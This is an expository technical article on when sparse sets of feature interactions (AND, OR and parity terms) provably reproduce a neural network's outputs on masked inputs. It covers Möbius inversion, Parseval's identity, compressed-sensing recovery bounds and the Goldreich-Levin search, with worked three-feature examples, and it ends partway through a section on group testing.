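# When a Sparse Set of Feature Interactions Provably Captures What a Neural Network Does

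## Describing a network by what happens when inputs are masked

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into numbers by passing it through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the parameters of those layers, often billions of them, but reading them seldom reveals why the network gave a particular answer. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained networks, therefore look for shorter descriptions. One family of methods lists interactions, which are sets of inputs or of the network's internal parts that act together, and gives each a number for its effect on the output. If a short list still predicts what the network does, a person can read and check it as an explanation. The mathematical question is when such a list provably reproduces the network's behaviour, over which inputs, and how much computation it takes to find.

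An example from language shows why to list sets of inputs and not just single inputs. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, a method for finding interactions in language models, use the film-review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". The positive sentiment comes from "never" and "fails" together, and masking "never" alone changes the model's prediction from positive to negative. Methods that score one word at a time instead assign positive sentiment to each of the two words separately.

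### Masks and masked outputs

An experimenter starts with one trained network and one fixed input, and divides the input into n features. A feature is any unit that the experimenter can keep or remove, such as a word, a sentence or an image patch. A mask specifies which features to keep, and a neutral value replaces the rest. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a successor to SPEX that needs less computation, illustrates this with "The sequel truly elevated the original". A mask that keeps words 1, 2, 5 and 6 leaves "The sequel", two blanks, and "the original".

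The experimenter runs the network on the masked input and records one number, such as a sentiment classifier's score for the positive class. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies the next word a language model produces and records log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of that word. For longer answers, Butler and colleagues use perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model's original answer becomes when part of the prompt is missing.

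The masked output is the function v, where v(S) is the number that results when the mask keeps exactly the features in the set S. With n features there are 2^n masks, so v is a table with 2^n entries. Ten features give 1,024 entries, and a thousand features give a 302-digit number of entries.

All the mathematics below concerns v, which depends not only on the network but also on the chosen input, how the experimenter divided that input into features, and the neutral value. To mask a word, Lou and colleagues replace its embedding (the vector that represents it inside the model) with a fixed baseline vector, while Kang and colleagues insert a special mask token. Each choice gives a different table for the same network. Researchers dispute whether a network's behaviour on these artificial inputs is a fair guide to its behaviour on ordinary ones.

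A three-feature example is small enough to work by hand. Call the features A, B and C, let each letter equal 1 when the mask keeps that feature and 0 when it does not, and suppose the score is

−A − 2B + 2C + 4AB.

The masks that keep nothing, A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and ABC then give outputs of 0, −1, −2, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 3, respectively. An experimenter would see only these eight outputs and would have to infer the formula from them.

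### AND interactions and why they always fit

An AND interaction is a term that contributes its effect only when the mask keeps every feature in its set. The number of features in the set is its order. The effect of a set S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where |S| is the number of features in S, and the subsets include S itself and the empty set. For the pair AB this comes to v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(nothing) = 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 4, which is what A and B add together beyond what each adds alone. The same sum gives −1 for A, −2 for B, 2 for C, and zero for everything else. The eight numbers have yielded the formula. The economist John Harsanyi defined this quantity in 1963 for coalitions of players in a game, so some authors call it the Harsanyi dividend or Harsanyi interaction; others call it the Möbius coefficient.

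The output for a masked input is the sum of the effects of every set inside the kept features. For the mask that keeps B and C, the sum is −2 + 2 + 0 = 0, which is the correct output. This equality always holds and is known as Möbius inversion. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, call it the "universal matching property" and prove it in a few lines. Their proof substitutes the formula for each effect into the sum for v(S), then collects the copies of some other masked output v(L), where L is a smaller set inside S. One copy appears for each set T that contains L and lies inside S, with a plus sign if T has an even number of features beyond L and a minus sign if it has an odd number. There are equally many of each, so the copies cancel and only v(S) remains. In the sum for v(ABC), for instance, v(A) appears with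 a plus sign in I(A) and I(ABC) and a minus sign in I(AB) and I(AC).

This argument uses no property of neural networks, so the AND effects would reproduce eight rolls of a die as exactly as they reproduce the eight scores. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024), where DNN stands for deep neural network, points out that the alternating sign in the formula is the only choice of coefficient for which the matching holds.

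Some of the literature infers more from the identity than it supports. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves the same matching theorem and concludes that it "guarantees that the causal graph encodes the same logic" as the network, where the causal graph is the list of interactions. But the theorem needs all 2^n interactions, as many as there are entries in the original table, so the list compresses nothing. The paper also calls its method for tuning the neutral values safe, because changing them always leaves the fitting error at exactly zero and affects only how many effects are large. Since the error is zero whatever neutral values are chosen, it is not evidence that the list encodes the network's logic.

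More recent work adds OR interactions, which contribute when the mask keeps at least one feature in the set. These are AND interactions with the roles of "kept" and "masked" exchanged. Lou and colleagues split the score into two parts, expand one in AND terms and the other in OR terms, and choose the split that makes the effects sparsest. The match is exact for every possible split, so it is guaranteed here too.

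The claim that a few terms are enough can be false. A function is sparse, relative to a stated kind of term, when few of its interactions differ appreciably from zero. The surrogate is the simple function built from the retained terms. The example is slightly sparse, with four of eight possible effects. Lou and colleagues report that 50 to 150 interactions per prompt are typically enough to approximate a language model's outputs on masked inputs. This is an empirical claim that would not hold for a table of die rolls.

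The AND effects also show information that the more familiar scores, which give each feature a single number, leave out. Ren, Gao and colleagues explain that the Shapley value, probably the best known of these scores, divides each interaction's effect equally among its members. Feature A gets −1 plus half of 4, which is 1; B gets −2 plus half of 4, which is 0; C gets 2. The three values add up to 3, the score of the full input. But although B's value is 0, B lowers the score by 2 when A is absent and raises it by 2 when A is present.

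### Parity interactions, Parseval's identity and R²

The same table has a second expansion. A parity interaction is a term whose sign depends on how many of its features the mask keeps: +1 for an even number, −1 for an odd number. In this convention, which Butler and colleagues also use, every term equals +1 when the mask removes all its features. The coefficient of a set T, also called a Fourier or Walsh–Hadamard coefficient, is an average over all masks,

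F(T) = (1/2^n) · Σ (−1)^|S∩T| · v(S), summed over all sets S,

where |S∩T| counts the features of T that the mask S keeps. To rebuild v(S), add up (−1)^|S∩T| · F(T) over all sets T. For the pair AB, the eight signed scores are 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, −1, 0 and 3. They sum to 8, so the coefficient is 1. The others are 0.5 for the constant (the empty set), −0.5 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C, and all the rest vanish.

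*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell and Tan, 2012) shows that every function on n bits has exactly one expansion of this kind, because the 2^n parity functions span a space of dimension 2^n and so form a basis. This is again an identity, and it also holds for die rolls. Unlike the AND terms, the parity terms are orthogonal. The product of two different parity terms is another parity term, which is +1 on half the masks and −1 on the other half, so it averages to zero.

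If we square the expansion of v and average over all masks, the cross terms vanish, so the average of v² equals the sum of the squared coefficients. This is Parseval's identity. The constant's coefficient is the mean of v, so the variance is the sum of the squares of all the other coefficients (O'Donnell, 2021). In the example, that is 0.25 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.25. Calculating the variance directly gives the same result, since the eight scores have a mean square of 2.5 and a mean of 0.5, and 2.5 − 0.5² = 2.25.

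Each parity term therefore owns a fixed share of the variance, and this makes the usual measure of faithfulness easy to compute. Faithfulness means agreement between a summary and the network over a stated set of inputs. Kang and colleagues, like Butler and colleagues, measure it with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the surrogate) / (sum of squared deviations of v from its mean),

where both sums run over all masks. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and a surrogate that always gives the mean scores 0. Drop the AB parity term from the example, with its squared coefficient of 1, and R² falls to 1 − 1/2.25, about 0.56.

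Dropping the AB term from the AND expansion is a different operation with a quite different result.

| Features kept | Masked output | Parity expansion without its AB term | AND expansion without its AB term |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| A | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A, B | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| A, C | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| R² | | 0.56 | −0.78 |

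The truncated AND surrogate is exactly right on six masks but wrong by 4 on the other two, so it scores below a constant guess. The truncated parity surrogate is wrong by 1 on all eight masks, yet it is the best possible fit without interactions. It simplifies to −1 + A + 2C, which gives A a positive weight even though its AND effect is negative. Both descriptions of A are correct, because the AND effect is what A does when every other feature is masked, while the parity coefficient reflects what A does on average over all settings of the other features.

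Sparsity depends on the choice of terms too. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* that a single AND of d features expands into 2^d parity terms, so an AND of ten features becomes 1,024 parity terms. Conversely, a parity term on d features expands into 2^d AND terms. Saying that a network has few interactions is therefore incomplete without saying which kind. The degree of a function, meaning the largest number of features in any of its terms, is the same in both expansions.

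R² weights every mask equally, and with 100 features nearly all masks keep about half of them. The original, unmasked input corresponds to only one of the 2^100 masks, so a surrogate can have an R² of almost 1 and still be badly wrong about that input. R² also depends on the variance of v, which changes with the neutral value, so scores from different masking schemes are not directly comparable.

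### Four things called a guarantee

Papers in this area use "guarantee" for at least four kinds of result, which have quite different assumptions and conclusions.

Möbius inversion and Parseval's identity are algebraic identities that hold for any table of numbers, so they apply to a network's outputs on every mask without any assumptions. Using them in full requires all 2^n masked outputs.

A recovery guarantee is a theorem that, under stated conditions, a method finds the true interactions from a stated number of queries (runs of the network on a chosen mask). Erginbas and colleagues prove one for AND interactions. If v has at most s non-zero effects, none of order above d, their method finds all of them exactly with a number of queries that grows in proportion to s·d·log(n/d). For 100 interactions of order at most 5 among 1,000 features, that product is about 3,800 (using base-2 logarithms).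 The number of queries is this product times some constant, compared with 2^1000 for querying every mask.

Besides sparsity, the theorem assumes that no group of non-zero effects sums to zero. The three-feature example breaks that assumption because B has an effect of −2 and C has an effect of +2. A search that splits the interactions into those that involve A and those that do not would query the mask BC, get 0, and discard both B and C as absent. Exact cancellation is unlikely when effects are arbitrary real numbers, as Erginbas and colleagues observe, but someone still has to check whether a given network meets the theorem's conditions.

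A statistical test assumes nothing about sparsity. It compares the finished surrogate with the network on random masks that were not used to build the surrogate. Kang and colleagues use 10,000 such masks for each input, and Butler and colleagues use 1,000. The test estimates average error well but provides very little information about rare failures. If a surrogate fails badly on one mask in 100,000, a test with 10,000 random masks will miss the failure about nine times in ten.

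A certificate is a proof about one particular network and one particular summary, valid for every input in a stated region. The table above is a certificate of sorts for the three-feature example, since it covers all eight masks and shows that the truncated parity surrogate is never off by more than 1. Checking every mask is feasible for ten or fifteen features, but larger numbers of features or continuous inputs require a proof. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses software for verifying neural networks to produce such proofs for circuits in vision models. A circuit is a subset of a network's internal components that supposedly produces some behaviour, and the proof establishes that the circuit agrees with the full model across a continuous region of inputs. The proof does not apply to other networks or to inputs outside that region.

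### Matching outputs and matching the computation

As described so far, all four kinds of result compare the explanation's outputs with the network's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call agreement between these outputs behavioural faithfulness. They distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's steps to match the model's internal steps. By their definition, the values the explanation predicts at each layer must be close to the network's activations there, over a stated distribution of inputs.

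Programs that compute in different ways can produce the same eight scores in this example. One could store the scores in a table and look them up. Another could compute −A − 2B + 2C + 4AB term by term. A third could compute 2C − A + 2B(2A − 1), which never forms the product 4AB as a separate quantity. All three have the same masked outputs, and therefore the same AND effects and parity coefficients, so masking A, B and C cannot distinguish them.

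Researchers differ on how much this limitation matters. Butler and colleagues use their method only to answer "what combinations of inputs matter?" and leave the question of how the model computes with those inputs to other work. Lou and colleagues go further and treat interactions as "primitive inference patterns" that the model uses. They argue that a short list of interactions could hardly predict exponentially many masked outputs by luck. Very few functions are sparse, so finding that v is one of them is a discovery about v. But it doesn't show how the model computes v, since the three programs above compute exactly the same function.

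Features can also be internal parts of the network. Butler and colleagues apply the same method to attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words, by switching heads off instead of masking words. The resulting interactions show which groups of heads the output depends on, which is closer to the mechanism than a list of words, but they do not show what any head computes.

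## Recovering parity interactions from random or chosen masks

Running the network on every mask would give every parity coefficient exactly, but with 100 features that would take 2^100 runs. Two approaches need far fewer. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, uses random masks and assumes that only a few coefficients matter. A search procedure that Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin devised for cryptography in 1989 chooses its masks deliberately. It doesn't assume sparsity, but it usually needs more runs.

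### Solving for more coefficients than there are masks

Suppose the experimenter draws m random masks and records the outputs in a list y. Each output is the sum of all N = 2^n coefficients, each with a plus or minus sign that depends on the mask. This gives a linear system, y = Wx, where x is the list of N unknown coefficients and W is a table with a row for each mask, a column for each parity term, and +1 or −1 in every cell. When m is smaller than N, infinitely many lists x fit the outputs. Identifying the right one relies on the assumption that x is s-sparse, meaning that at most s of its entries are non-zero.

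Two features are enough to see how this works. Let the true function be 2 times the parity term for B, so the output is 2 when the mask removes B and −2 when it keeps B. The experimenter queries three of the four masks (nothing, A, and B) and gets 2, 2 and −2. Every solution then has the form

(constant, A, B, AB) = (t, −t, 2 − t, t)

for some number t. Least squares, the usual way to choose among many solutions, minimises the sum of squares. It gives t = 1/2, which makes all four coefficients non-zero and predicts an output of 0 for the mask AB. The sparsest solution has t = 0. It is the true function, and it correctly predicts −2.

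Finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard in general, so compressed sensing instead minimises the sum of the absolute values of the solution's entries, called the l1 norm. In the example this is 3|t| + |2 − t|, which is smallest at t = 0, so l1 minimisation also recovers the true solution. Rudelson and Vershynin, in *Sparse reconstruction by convex relaxation*, write the minimisation as a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

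The only changes to the coefficients that leave all three recorded outputs the same are multiples of (1, −1, −1, 1). Each entry of that vector is smaller in absolute value than the other three combined, so moving away from a one-term solution in this direction always adds more to the l1 norm than it removes. This is why the method works here. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, state the general condition, called the null space property. In every non-zero vector that can be added to the coefficients without changing the recorded outputs, any s entries must have a smaller l1 norm than all the remaining entries. They prove that l1 minimisation recovers every s-sparse list if and only if this condition holds.

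In this example, the three masks can't identify every function with two terms. The constant minus the A term gives outputs of 0, 2 and 0 on them, and so does the B term minus the AB term, but on the mask AB the two functions give 2 and −2. Both have two nonzero coefficients with the same l1 norm, and no method could choose between them from these three outputs. In general, two different s-sparse functions can differ in up to 2s terms, so recovering every s-sparse function takes at least 2s masks.

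### Coherence and restricted isometry

The null space property is impractical to check directly for a large table, so it is usually established through a stronger condition. The simplest is a bound on the coherence μ, the largest absolute correlation between any two columns of W. Two parity columns are exactly uncorrelated over all 2^n masks but only approximately so over a random sample. If Wh = 0 for a nonzero vector h, the other columns, weighted by their entries in h, must cancel each weighted column. Since no correlation exceeds μ, each entry of h is at most μ/(1 + μ) times the l1 norm of h in absolute value. When μ < 1/(2s − 1), any s entries therefore make up less than half of that norm, which gives the null space property.

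Recovery guarantees based on coherence require m to grow with the square of s. *Restricted isometric compression of sparse datasets into low-dimensional varieties* (2024) notes that the Welch bound keeps μ above a constant divided by √m for any choice of measurements. That constant is close to 1 when columns far outnumber rows. For s = 50, μ must be below 1/99, so m must be at least about 9,800.

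Coherence looks at columns two at a time. The restricted isometry property, which Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao introduced, looks at s of them together. W has this property, at order s with constant δ, if every s-sparse x satisfies

(1 − δ)·‖x‖² ≤ (1/m)·‖Wx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)·‖x‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. For masks this has a concrete meaning. By Parseval's identity, ‖x‖² is the mean square output of the function over all 2^n masks. The middle quantity is the mean square over the m sampled masks. The property therefore means that one sample of masks gives a good estimate of the mean square of every function with at most s parity terms.

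This is why a fit on a few thousand masks can carry over to 2^100 masks. Suppose two functions with s terms each agree on the sample. Their difference has at most 2s terms and a mean square of zero on the sample. If the property holds at order 2s, the difference is zero on every mask, so the two functions are the same. Chou and colleagues report that l1 minimisation finds the function and tolerates small errors if the constant at order 2s is below 1/√2, and that no larger threshold is enough.

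### How many random masks are enough

Haviv and Regev (2015), in *The Restricted Isometry Property of Subsampled Fourier Matrices*, prove that a random sample of rows has the restricted isometry property with high probability once the number of rows reaches a constant times

s · log² s · log N.

Despite the title, the theorem covers any N × N unitary matrix whose entries are all at most a constant times 1/√N in size. A real matrix is unitary when its rows are perpendicular and have length 1. The Walsh–Hadamard matrix, the full table of parity signs divided by √N, meets both conditions. Its entries are all 1/√N in size, so each row has length 1. The entry-by-entry products of the rows for two different masks are +1/N for half the parity terms and −1/N for the other half, so they sum to zero and the rows are perpendicular. The theorem therefore applies to masked networks if the masks are uniformly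 random and the function is close to s-sparse in the parity basis.

Since N = 2^n, log N is proportional to n, so doubling the number of features only doubles the number of masks needed. Candès and Tao's first bound had a factor of (log N)^6, and later work has reduced it. Most recently, *Fourier Ratio and Restricted Isometry via Entropic Descent* (Burstein, Iosevich and Krause, 2026) removes one factor of log s and replaces log N with log(2eN/s).

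All these counts guarantee that one draw of masks works for every s-sparse function at once, which is more than most explanations need. Explaining one network on one input involves a single function, fixed before the draw, and Chou and colleagues note that about s · log N masks are then enough. The stronger guarantee matters if an experimenter reuses one set of masks for thousands of inputs.

Chou and colleagues give a constant times s · log(eN/s) as the minimum number of linear measurements needed to recover all nearly sparse functions stably. For random parity rows the minimum can be higher. Suppose a function equals 1 when the mask removes all of ten particular features and 0 otherwise. It has 1,024 parity terms but is non-zero on only one mask in 1,024. A sample of 600 random masks misses every non-zero output with probability 56%, and the function then looks identical to zero. *An Improved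 Lower Bound for Sparse Reconstruction from Subsampled Hadamard Matrices* (Błasiok, Lopatto and colleagues, 2019) uses a large family of such functions to show that some member is almost certainly zero on every sampled mask unless the number of masks is at least of order s · log s · log(N/s). Burstein and colleagues' count matches this bound, which settles the question in the range the proof covers. But the proof requires s to be at least n^12, which is 10^24 for 100 features. It doesn't apply to lists short enough to read, for which the exact count is still open.

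### Limiting the order to make the computation possible

Few masks suffice, but the linear program still has one unknown for each column of W. With 100 features, that is 2^100 unknowns (about 10^30), too many for any computer to store. The theorems show that the outputs are enough to determine the coefficients, but they do not give a practical way to compute them.

The usual remedy is to assume that high-order interactions are negligible and keep only the columns for low-order ones. With 100 features and order at most 3, the candidates are the constant, 100 single features, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, or 166,751 in all. The matrix is no longer square, so Haviv and Regev's theorem does not apply as stated. Chou and colleagues give a version for any functions that are bounded and orthonormal under the sampling distribution, which includes any subset of the parity terms. Vershynin's *Introduction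 to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2012) takes a different approach to the same class of matrices, starting from independent rows with bounded entries.

For s = 50 and one fixed function, the count is 50 · ln 166,751, or about 600 masks. The table compares this with the other counts, all computed with natural logarithms and every unknown constant set to 1.

| Promise, for s = 50 and 100 features | Order of the count | All 2^100 parity terms | The 166,751 terms of order at most 3 |
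|---|---|---|---|
| Recover one function fixed in advance | s · ln N | 3,500 | 600 |
| Recover every s-sparse function from one draw | s · ln² s · ln N | 53,000 | 9,200 |
| Minimum for stable recovery of every s-sparse function | s · ln(eN/s) | 3,300 | 460 |
| Minimum for exact recovery without noise | 2s | 100 | 100 |

The constants matter. Rudelson and Vershynin work one out for measurements with normally distributed entries, which are easier to analyse but which no mask can produce. Their bound is about 11.7 · s · (1.5 + ln(N/s)), or 5,600 measurements for the short list, though they add that the method does much better in practice than such guarantees suggest. The figure of 600 is a guide to how the number of measurements scales, not a guarantee that 600 are enough.

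The experimenter also cannot confirm that a particular sample of masks is a good one. Testing the restricted isometry property means examining every set of s columns, and Burstein and colleagues say that certifying a given sample efficiently would take new ideas. The theorem gives only a high probability of success before the masks are drawn.

Even with this remedy, 1,000 features and order at most 5 give about 8.3 trillion candidates. Recovery would still need only around 1,500 masks for s = 50, but the linear program would again be too large to solve. SPEX, the method for language models from the previous section, avoids listing every candidate by choosing masks that make groups of coefficients add together and then decoding the sums.

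### What happens when the function is only nearly sparse

A trained network is unlikely to have exactly 50 non-zero coefficients. The useful theorem is therefore the one about stable recovery, which bounds the error in terms of how far the assumptions fail. Burstein and colleagues include a short proof. It assumes the restricted isometry property at order 3s, and it allows errors in the recorded outputs with a root mean square of at most ν. The program then minimises the l1 norm over all coefficient lists that fit the outputs to within ν. The recovered list x̂ satisfies

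‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ C · ( σ/√s + ν ),

where σ is the l1 norm of everything outside the s largest coefficients. That remainder is the error of the best s-term approximation. Following the proof through with δ = 1/8, the value they use, gives explicit constants, 2.7 on the first term and 5.7 on the second.

By Parseval's identity, the left side is the surrogate's root-mean-square error over all 2^n masks. Squaring the bound and dividing by the variance of v gives the largest possible value of 1 − R². Someone explaining a network would want to know this, but each of the bound's two terms has a limitation.

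The first term measures the leftover coefficients by their l1 norm, which can be large even when each coefficient is tiny, if there are many of them. For example, suppose a function has 50 large coefficients and 10,000 small ones of 0.001 each. Dropping the small ones gives a root-mean-square error of only 0.1, but their l1 norm is 10, so σ/√s is 1.4 and the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most 3.8.

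The second term matters even though a network run twice on the same masked input normally gives the same output, because an experimenter who keeps only low-order columns has to count everything of higher order as noise. The theorem allows this because it does not require the noise to be random. Suppose that a fraction p of the variance lies in interactions above order 3. Then ν is about √p standard deviations, and the bound on the squared error is 32p times the variance. Once p exceeds 1/32, or about 3%, the theorem no longer guarantees that the surrogate beats a constant guess. The surrogate may perform far better than this worst-case bound, but the evidence for that has to come from testing it on fresh masks.

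### Why choosing the masks helps

Random masks also have a computational weakness. Suppose the output is the parity of ten unknown features out of 100, and each output has a 10% chance of showing the wrong sign. A few hundred random masks contain enough information to identify the ten features, but the obvious method tries all 17 trillion sets of ten, and nobody knows a fundamentally faster one. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), no known algorithm learns a noisy parity of k of n features from random examples in time n^o(k), meaning with an exponent that grows more slowly than k. This is the sparse form of learning parity with noise. The difficulty of that problem is a conjecture, but researchers trust it enough to base other results on it. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations*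 (2026), for example, derives a hardness result from the assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the general problem.

The same task is easy if the experimenter can choose the masks. To test feature i, the experimenter compares the outputs for a random mask and a second mask that differs only in feature i. Without noise, the two outputs have opposite signs exactly when i belongs to the parity. With 10% noise, the comparison is correct 82% of the time, so a majority vote over 50 such pairs is almost always right. Testing all 100 features this way takes 10,000 runs, and the chance of any mistake is below 1%.

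Goldreich and Levin's method extends this idea from a single parity to functions that merely correlate with one. *Learning Decision Trees Using the Fourier Spectrum* (Kushilevitz and Mansour, 1993) turned the method into a search for all of a function's large Fourier coefficients. *Finding Significant Fourier Coefficients* (2016) credits Kushilevitz and Mansour as the first to explicitly treat functions with more than one large coefficient, and notes that their version works for any real-valued function on n bits.

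### The bucket search

The experimenter first scales the outputs to lie between −1 and 1. This is easy for a probability, but a log-odds score has no fixed limits and must be clipped first. The mean of v² is then at most 1, and by Parseval's identity it equals the sum of all squared coefficients. At most 1/θ² coefficients can therefore be θ or larger in size, since otherwise their squares would add up to more than 1. For θ = 0.1, the limit is 100 coefficients, however many features the network has. This holds for any function with outputs in this range, sparse or not.

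The search exploits this by sorting coefficients into buckets. The energy of a bucket is the sum of the squares of its coefficients.

1. Put all 2^n coefficients in one bucket.
2. Split each bucket in two according to whether the set contains the next feature.
3. Estimate the energy of each new bucket, and discard those clearly below θ².
4. Repeat until every feature has had its turn. Each surviving bucket then holds a single coefficient.

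A bucket containing a coefficient of size θ or more has energy at least θ², so the search keeps it unless the energy estimate is wrong. The energies of all buckets add up to at most 1, so the search follows only about 1/θ² branches at each level of a tree with 2^n leaves.

This is possible because relatively few runs of the network can estimate the energy of a very large bucket. Suppose the search has already split on the first k features, and a bucket contains all sets whose members among those k are exactly U. To estimate the bucket's energy, the search draws a random setting z of the remaining features and two independent random settings a and b of the first k. It runs the network on the masks (a, z) and (b, z), then multiplies the two outputs together and by the parity signs of U on a and on b. The average of this product over many draws estimates the bucket's energy.

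This holds because, for a fixed z, averaging the output times the parity sign over a gives some number g(z), and averaging over b gives the same number. Since a and b are independent, the product averages to g(z)². The coefficients in g's parity expansion are exactly those in the bucket, so by Parseval's identity the mean of g² over z is the sum of their squares. The method needs pairs of masks that share the same z, so random masks will not work.

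The three-feature example from the previous section, −A − 2B + 2C + 4AB, illustrates the search. I leave out the scaling to keep the numbers simple, so the total energy is 2.5. Setting θ to 0.8 gives a cut-off of 0.64.

 

Splitting on A gives two buckets with an energy of 1.25 each. For the sets that contain A, the estimate compares outputs with and without A. Half the difference is 0.5, −1.5, 0.5 and −1.5 for the four settings of B and C, and the mean square of these is 1.25. Splitting on B gives four buckets:

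- sets with both A and B: 1
- sets with A but not B: 0.25
- sets with B but not A: 0
- sets with neither: 1.25

The search discards the two middle buckets. Splitting the others on C leaves the two largest coefficients, AB and C, each with an energy of 1, and drops the constant (0.25) and ABC (0). Because energies are squares, positive and negative coefficients in the same bucket cannot cancel. The coefficients of AND terms can, because those terms are not orthogonal, so neither this search nor the restricted isometry theorems apply to them directly.

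*Approximating Sumset Size* (2021) states the guarantee with estimation errors included. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the allowed chance of failure, the list contains every coefficient of size θ or more and none smaller than θ/2. The plain version of the search needs on the order of n/θ⁶ samples, because it handles about 1/θ² buckets in each of n rounds and needs around 1/θ⁴ samples per bucket to estimate an energy near θ². According to *Preserving Randomness for Adaptive Algorithms* (2016), Bshouty and colleagues reduced this to the order of (n/θ²) · log(n/(δθ)) for functions with outputs of ±1.

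The search needs more runs than compressed sensing, but it has no cap on order and never handles a list of 2^n unknowns. If 50 equal coefficients carry a total energy of 1, each is about 0.14. With 100 features and a 1% chance of failure, the improved count is then about 56,000 runs, against 600 for l1 minimisation with the order capped at 3 (both without their constants). The search needs many more runs if the outputs vary little within their range, because the coefficients are then small.

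### Measuring what the summary misses

The search returns a list of sets. To build a surrogate, the experimenter still has to estimate their coefficients, each of which is an average over random masks. *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025) states that estimating one coefficient to within ε, with failure probability δ, takes on the order of (1/ε²) · log(1/δ) runs, and the same masks can be used for the whole list. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* explains that the surrogate's error comes from the small coefficients the search left out and from inaccuracy in the estimates of those it kept. By Parseval's identity, the mean squared error over all masks equals the sum of the squares of the omitted coefficients and the estimation errors.

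The search works on any bounded function, but the list it returns may explain very little of that function. If every mask of 20 features is assigned a random value of ±1, each coefficient will be around 0.001, and a search with θ = 0.1 correctly returns an empty list. By contrast, l1 minimisation over all the parity terms would return a list that fits the sampled masks perfectly but fails to predict the values on the rest.

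Parseval's identity gives a simple check for this. The mean of v² over random masks estimates the total energy, and subtracting the squares of the listed coefficients leaves the energy that the summary misses. In the three-feature example, the total is 2.5 and the list captures 2, so 0.5 is missing. The constant term accounts for half of that and is easy to add. With it included, the surrogate misses 0.25 out of a variance of 2.25, so R² is 0.89.

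In practice both quantities are estimates, and errors in the coefficients can make the difference too small or even negative. The held-out test from the previous section is safer because it includes both sources of error, and it works equally well for a surrogate from l1 minimisation. With 10,000 masks and outputs between −1 and 1, the mean of v² is accurate to about 0.016 with 99% confidence. That is good if the variance is 0.5, but if the variance is 0.05, the same error would shift R² by about a third.

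The compressed-sensing theorems assume sparsity, which an experimenter cannot verify before the experiment. Afterwards, the experimenter can use the residual energy to check whether a short list of interactions was enough for this network and this input, on average over uniformly random masks.

### The search on trained networks

The theorems fit best when the network's inputs are already bits, because every setting of the features is then an ordinary input. *Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes* (2023) studies one such network, TurboAE, which learned to encode messages so that they survive transmission errors. The input space has 2^100 points, and the search used 800 queries, which the researchers chose as a reasonable budget and did not derive from the theorem. They started with a threshold of 0.5 to see whether one parity dominated. For one of the network's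 three blocks, the estimate converged quickly, probably because the true function there is a parity. Another block had several equally large coefficients.

In *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025) apply a modified search to the inside of a network. Their features are the neurons of one layer, each recorded as on or off, and the function is the effect of that on-off pattern on an output score. They tested the search on a classifier of handwritten digits and on RoBERTa, a language model further trained to recognise sentiment. In these experiments, each on-off pattern matched only one set of activations, so rounding the activations lost no information, though they are unsure how general this is.

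They first tested the method on a function of four bits with known coefficients: one of size 5/8, three of 3/8 and twelve of 1/8. The energy, which is the sum of the squared coefficients, is 1. The largest coefficient captures 39% of it and the top four capture 81%, so even for this small function, a short list of coefficients would leave out some of the energy. The method recovered the true importance of each variable exactly, both for a network with hand-set weights and for a trained one, while the eight standard methods they compared it with all showed some error. When they added irrelevant noise variables, their method also made errors, but smaller ones than the other methods did.

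Uniformly random patterns of neurons are a problem, however, because most of them never occur when the network runs normally. Reing and colleagues therefore set the function to zero on every pattern outside the data. In their example with five variables, only four of the 32 possible patterns occur. On those four, the output equals X3, but it also equals X4, the product X1·X2, and the product of all five variables. Eight coefficients have a size of exactly 1/8 and the rest are zero, so a plain search would give a five-way interaction the same weight as a single variable.

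Before adding a variable to a set, their modified search checks whether the variable is nearly a copy of some combination already in the set, and rejects it if so. This removes the spurious five-way term and increases the running time by only a constant factor. The check cannot determine whether the network uses X3 or X4, because the two never differ on the patterns that occur.

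## Recovering AND interactions by group testing

AND interactions are easier to interpret than parities but harder to recover, and neither method from the previous section works on them directly.

An experimenter could recover the parity coefficients and translate them into AND coefficients, but an AND of d features spreads over 2^d parity terms, each with only 1/2^d of the effect. Fifty ANDs of five features each, among 100 features, can produce about 1,400 parity terms. By the s · ln N count, compressed sensing would then need around 25,000 masks, and its linear program would have 79 million unknowns.

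### Why standard compressed sensing fails

The alternative is to put AND terms in the columns of the linear system. When one set of features consists of another set plus one more feature, every mask that keeps the larger set also keeps the smaller one, so their columns overlap. Erginbas and colleagues calculate that the correlation between the two columns is about √p if masks keep each feature with probability p. For p = 1/2 the correlation is 0.71, but the coherence guarantee for 50 terms requires it to be below 1/99.

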